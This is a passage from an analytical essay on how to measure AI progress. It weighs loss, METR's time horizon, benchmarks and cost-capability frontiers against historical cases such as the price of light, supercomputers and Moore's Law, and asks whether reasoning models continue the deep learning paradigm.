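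Users of AI systems have very different needs. For a student who wants an essay checked, AI may have stopped improving in 2024, and for a mathematician it may have become useful only in 2026. What a specific group of users pays for is therefore a good basis for choosing a variable, but no common unit measures performance for users in general.

### What stays comparable when methods change

Nordhaus could put a wood fire and a fluorescent bulb in one series because the lumen-hour does not depend on how the light is made. In a similar British series from Our World in Data, which covers seven centuries, a million lumen-hours cost around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. The unit stayed the same throughout, although all three inputs to the calculation changed greatly, namely the price of the energy source and the price and efficiency of the equipment.

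A long record needs a unit that keeps its meaning as systems change, which favours time horizon. An hour of skilled work means the same thing whether a bare language model or an agent with a browser replaces it. Loss is less suitable because it doesn't measure what a system works out before answering.

The time horizon is still a much less stable unit than the lumen-hour. Both depend on people, since the lumen is weighted by the eye's sensitivity to light and the time horizon is based on how long workers take to do a task. Eyes have changed very little since the 1300s, but working times vary widely between people, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the same code.

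Comparability also has a serious drawback for the study of trajectories. When a unit does not depend on the method, readers cannot tell from the series when the method changed. From 1883 to 1990 the filament bulb became 5.4 times as efficient, a rate of 1.6 percent a year. Ending the series with the fluorescent bulb of 1992 raises the rate to 3.0 percent a year. That second rate describes electric lighting as a whole, and someone who sees only that rate cannot tell that a different kind of lamp produced much of the gain. The change of lamp is irrelevant to the person paying the bill, but it is the main thing to know when asking whether a technology still has room to improve.

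### The most regular trend

One could also choose the variable whose data follow the simplest curve. A regular curve is useful for forecasting, and it may suggest that the variable is close to whatever drives the improvement.

Basnet and Magee offer a theory of why this might be so. They define performance as how well an artefact achieves its intended function, and report that it usually grows exponentially, at rates from 3 to 65 percent a year in the fields studied. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. Fields improve at different rates for two reasons. First, where the parts of a product interact strongly, changing one part disturbs others, so fewer ideas can be used. Second, performance depends on design parameters through power laws whose exponents vary by field.

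The power laws make it hard to choose a variable by how regularly it grows. If one variable is a fixed power of another and one grows exponentially, so does the other, at a different rate, and both plot as straight lines on a logarithmic axis. METR's slowest estimate is that time horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, or 240 percent, well outside the range that Basnet and Magee give. Deep learning may be that unusual, or time horizon could be, for example, the 2.4th power of a quantity that grows 65 percent a year, which would give about the same rate. We can't tell which is true from the regularity of the horizon's growth.

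Regularity also depends on the horizontal axis. Loss follows a smooth curve against training compute, while OpenAI's series has a long flat stretch when plotted against time. The Epoch index and the time horizon show more regular trends against time, with the index measured in points and the horizon in doublings.

Other researchers doubt that technologies improve regularly at all. Business schools have long taught that performance follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a plateau. Sood and Tellis (2004), in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, examined performance data for 23 technologies and found irregular steps, with long periods of no growth followed by a jump. None of the technologies followed an S-curve. This need not contradict Basnet and Magee, because a field that contains several technologies can improve fairly steadily while each of them improves in steps,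 and a fifty-year trend can include pauses that look like the end of progress at the time.

In deep learning, neither a straight line nor a plateau reliably shows how performance will change next. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss, for example, was temporary.

### Trajectories that people make come true

Sood and Tellis ask in their subtitle whether the S-curve is a "Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". A company that expects a technology to plateau may stop investing in it, and the technology then stops improving. MacKenzie thinks that similar self-fulfilling expectations keep trajectories going.

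MacKenzie accepts that persistent patterns of technological change exist, but objects to calling them natural. Dosi had written that a path, once selected, shows a momentum of its own. MacKenzie answers that these patterns have "momentum, but never momentum of its own". Engineers, managers and investors expect a pattern to continue, plan accordingly, and so help to continue it. Companies that dislike a trend may still follow it for fear of rivals, as when a manager reluctantly mechanises a factory because the alternative seems to be going out of business.

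MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie how he had used such an estimate.

1. He decided that the new machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor.
2. An expert on microchips told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast.
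3. He needed a further factor of 2.5, so he designed the machine to use several processors at once.

Designers started with the expected rate and based the design on it. They also avoided aiming higher, because that would have raised the cost and the risk of failure. Few customers would pay more than $20 million for a machine, and a designer who ignored that limit would have had trouble with his managers.

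MacKenzie also applies the argument to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He does not claim that believing in a trend is enough to make it happen. Many technological prophecies fail, and the material world limits which ones can succeed. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* similarly argues that there are physical limits on how fast manufacturers can learn to shrink circuits, but that influential people's announcements about the pace also affect it.

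If MacKenzie is right, the grounds for choosing a variable are less independent than they seem. Engineers may use a trend as a guide because it has been regular, and their doing so may be what keeps it regular.

### What AI companies aim at

The time horizon is the obvious candidate for a self-fulfilling trend in AI. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory", and that chief executives had changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments. This fits MacKenzie's account of investors acting on a curve. But this is a journalist's description of the companies' motives, and they would have bought many chips anyway to serve paying customers.

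The dates are also evidence against the idea. METR published its chart in 2025, using models released since 2019, so the chart cannot have caused the trend it first revealed. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said her team had not expected such a clear trend. Since then the horizon has grown faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days. The supercomputer designers treated the expected rate as a sensible target and did not aim higher. If AI companies had done the same, the horizon should have stayed near the old trend. The chart may well have encouraged investment, but there is little sign that it determined how fast the horizon grew.

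Loss is a better fit in one respect, because a developer that can forecast the final loss of a large training run has a target and can treat a worse result as a fault to find and repair. This target resembles the ETA 10 designer's factor of ten. However, MacKenzie's mechanism relies on an expectation that competitors share, and for years the leading companies kept their losses secret. This may be changing, now that OpenAI has published both its series and an expected value for its next model. If developers ever agree to Pachocki's proposed limits, they would be deliberately using an expected loss to hold back their ambitions.

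Benchmarks direct effort, since companies compete on the scores and can train on similar tasks. But they are targets more than prophecies in MacKenzie's sense, because a prophecy needs an expected rate of improvement that people try to maintain, and no benchmark lasts long enough to have one.

So the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that companies pay attention to these measures, but it shows much less about whether shared expectations determined how fast the measures improved. An account from inside an AI company would be far stronger evidence than total spending on chips if, like the ETA 10 designer's account, it showed that the expected figure came before the design decisions.

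### A variable for each purpose, or a frontier

None of these grounds justifies the same variable for everyone. One response is to choose the variable by purpose. A developer deciding whether to start a training run can use loss, a company deciding whether to buy coding agents can use the cost of a completed task, and a government worried about AI systems that carry out long projects by themselves can use time horizon.

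This is sensible advice for anyone with a decision to make. It is less helpful in public arguments about "AI progress", where people often leave the purpose vague. It also lets people choose a purpose after seeing the curves. Purposes change too. In 1978 a buyer of disk drives might have sincerely said that only capacity mattered, then bought a smaller machine a year or two later.

Another response is that no one should choose a single variable, because a trajectory in Dosi's sense is a moving frontier. On this view, neither disk drive chart was wrong. The 14-inch drive stored a megabyte more cheaply and the eight-inch drive took up less room, so both belonged on the frontier.

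Drawing a frontier still requires choosing its axes, however. Before 1979, most people drawing one for disk drives would probably have used capacity and cost and left out size, and their chart would have placed the new drives behind the frontier. Adding more axes protects against such omissions, but it also puts more products on the frontier, and a chart that counts most products as the best available is of little use for measuring progress. If the characteristics of 100 products vary independently of one another, on average about 5 products will be on a frontier with two characteristics, 14 on one with three, 28 on one with four, and 59 on one with six, the number used in the aircraft study.

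For deep learning, a frontier with one measure of capability and one of cost seems a reasonable compromise, because it has few enough axes that a system can clearly fall behind. The earlier grounds are still useful for choosing the measure of capability. Comparability matters most for a record that spans several kinds of system, while a particular buyer cares most about the tasks they want done.

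### Longer reasoning at run time

Reasoning models are the hardest case for all these approaches. Do they continue deep learning's trajectory or start another one?

They do not fall on the curve at all when performance is measured by the base model's loss. Someone who defines the trajectory by loss would have to say that it paused and something else took over.

Measured by time horizon, reasoning models continue the curve. A trend that starts at GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023 and doubles every 207 days reaches about 33 minutes by December 2024, when o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes, and about 52 minutes by April 2025, when o3 reached 110. So o1 is close to the trend and o3 is one doubling ahead, though some of the agreement arises because METR included recent models when fitting the trend. The Epoch index is less clear, since separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit it well.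 On that index, reasoning models can be read either as faster progress in the same direction or as a second line.

On a frontier of cost and capability, part of the gain is movement along the frontier. To illustrate how large that part might be, the following invented example lists the best success rate buyers can get at each price before and after a reasoning model comes out.

| Cost per attempt | Before | After |
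|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 20% | 20% |
| $0.10 | 30% | 35% |
| $1 | 32% | 60% |

A company used to spend a cent per attempt and now spends a dollar, and its success rate has risen from 20 to 60 percent. If it had spent the dollar before the new model existed, it would have gained 12 percentage points, so the other 28 came from the new model. But if it had adopted the new model and kept spending a cent, it would have gained nothing, so all 40 points came from the extra spending. Both calculations are correct. Spending and technology each made the other more valuable, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them.

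The example also shows why "they just spend more on each answer" is an incomplete description of reasoning models. Before the new model, raising spending from ten cents to a dollar per answer barely improved performance. The developer's training made high reasoning effort useful, which moved the expensive end of the frontier outward.

This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that higher spending accompanied only part of the measured progress.

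The most plausible reading is that reasoning opened a second direction of advance within the same paradigm. Developers still train very large networks in much the same way, but they now also train them on whole chains of reasoning, and they can now improve results either during training or afterwards. The theory allows a paradigm to have more than one such direction, as with civil and military aircraft. Evidence from 2026 also supports this reading. OpenAI's base-model loss fell steeply while its models went on reasoning at length, and developers would have had little reason to return to pretraining if reasoning had replaced the older direction.

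### Claims that the paradigm persists

People who believe that deep learning has a long future often point to a curve that is still rising, usually time horizon. That shows the service is improving, but it is weak evidence about the paradigm, because a measure of service can keep improving when the method changes. The price of light kept falling as oil gave way to gas and gas to electricity. The ETA 10's designer kept to the expected speed by changing how the machine worked. If developers replaced large trained networks with a quite different method next year, a chart of time horizon might show nothing unusual.

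The opposite inference, that a paradigm is exhausted because one direction has stalled, is no better. People who declared pretraining exhausted in 2024 had some reason to say that this direction had stalled, but a paradigm can contain several directions, and engineers who get stuck on one will try another.

Judging whether the paradigm persists requires looking at how the systems work and saying in advance what would count as a different paradigm. For example, deep learning could be said to have been replaced if the leading systems no longer get most of their abilities from training large networks. Without such a criterion, someone defending the claim that the trajectory continues can switch from loss to benchmarks when loss stalls, and from benchmarks to time horizon when the benchmarks saturate. Some variable will nearly always still be improving, so the claim could almost never turn out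 to be false.

Even a paradigm that persists by this test may owe part of its success to investment. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, describe how this could happen. Deep learning became practical in the 2010s, partly because graphics chips designed for video games happened to suit it. Its success attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing, which made it more successful still. To see whether other approaches had suffered, they used a statistical model to sort a large archive of AI papers by topic. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years, and that research involving private companies was less varied than academic research and more influential.

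Those data end before the present boom, and research can also narrow because scientists have found what works. But the data make it hard to attribute deep learning's lead to its merits alone, because competing approaches that receive little money produce little evidence of whether they work. A forecast that the paradigm will last another ten years is therefore partly a forecast that investors will keep funding it.
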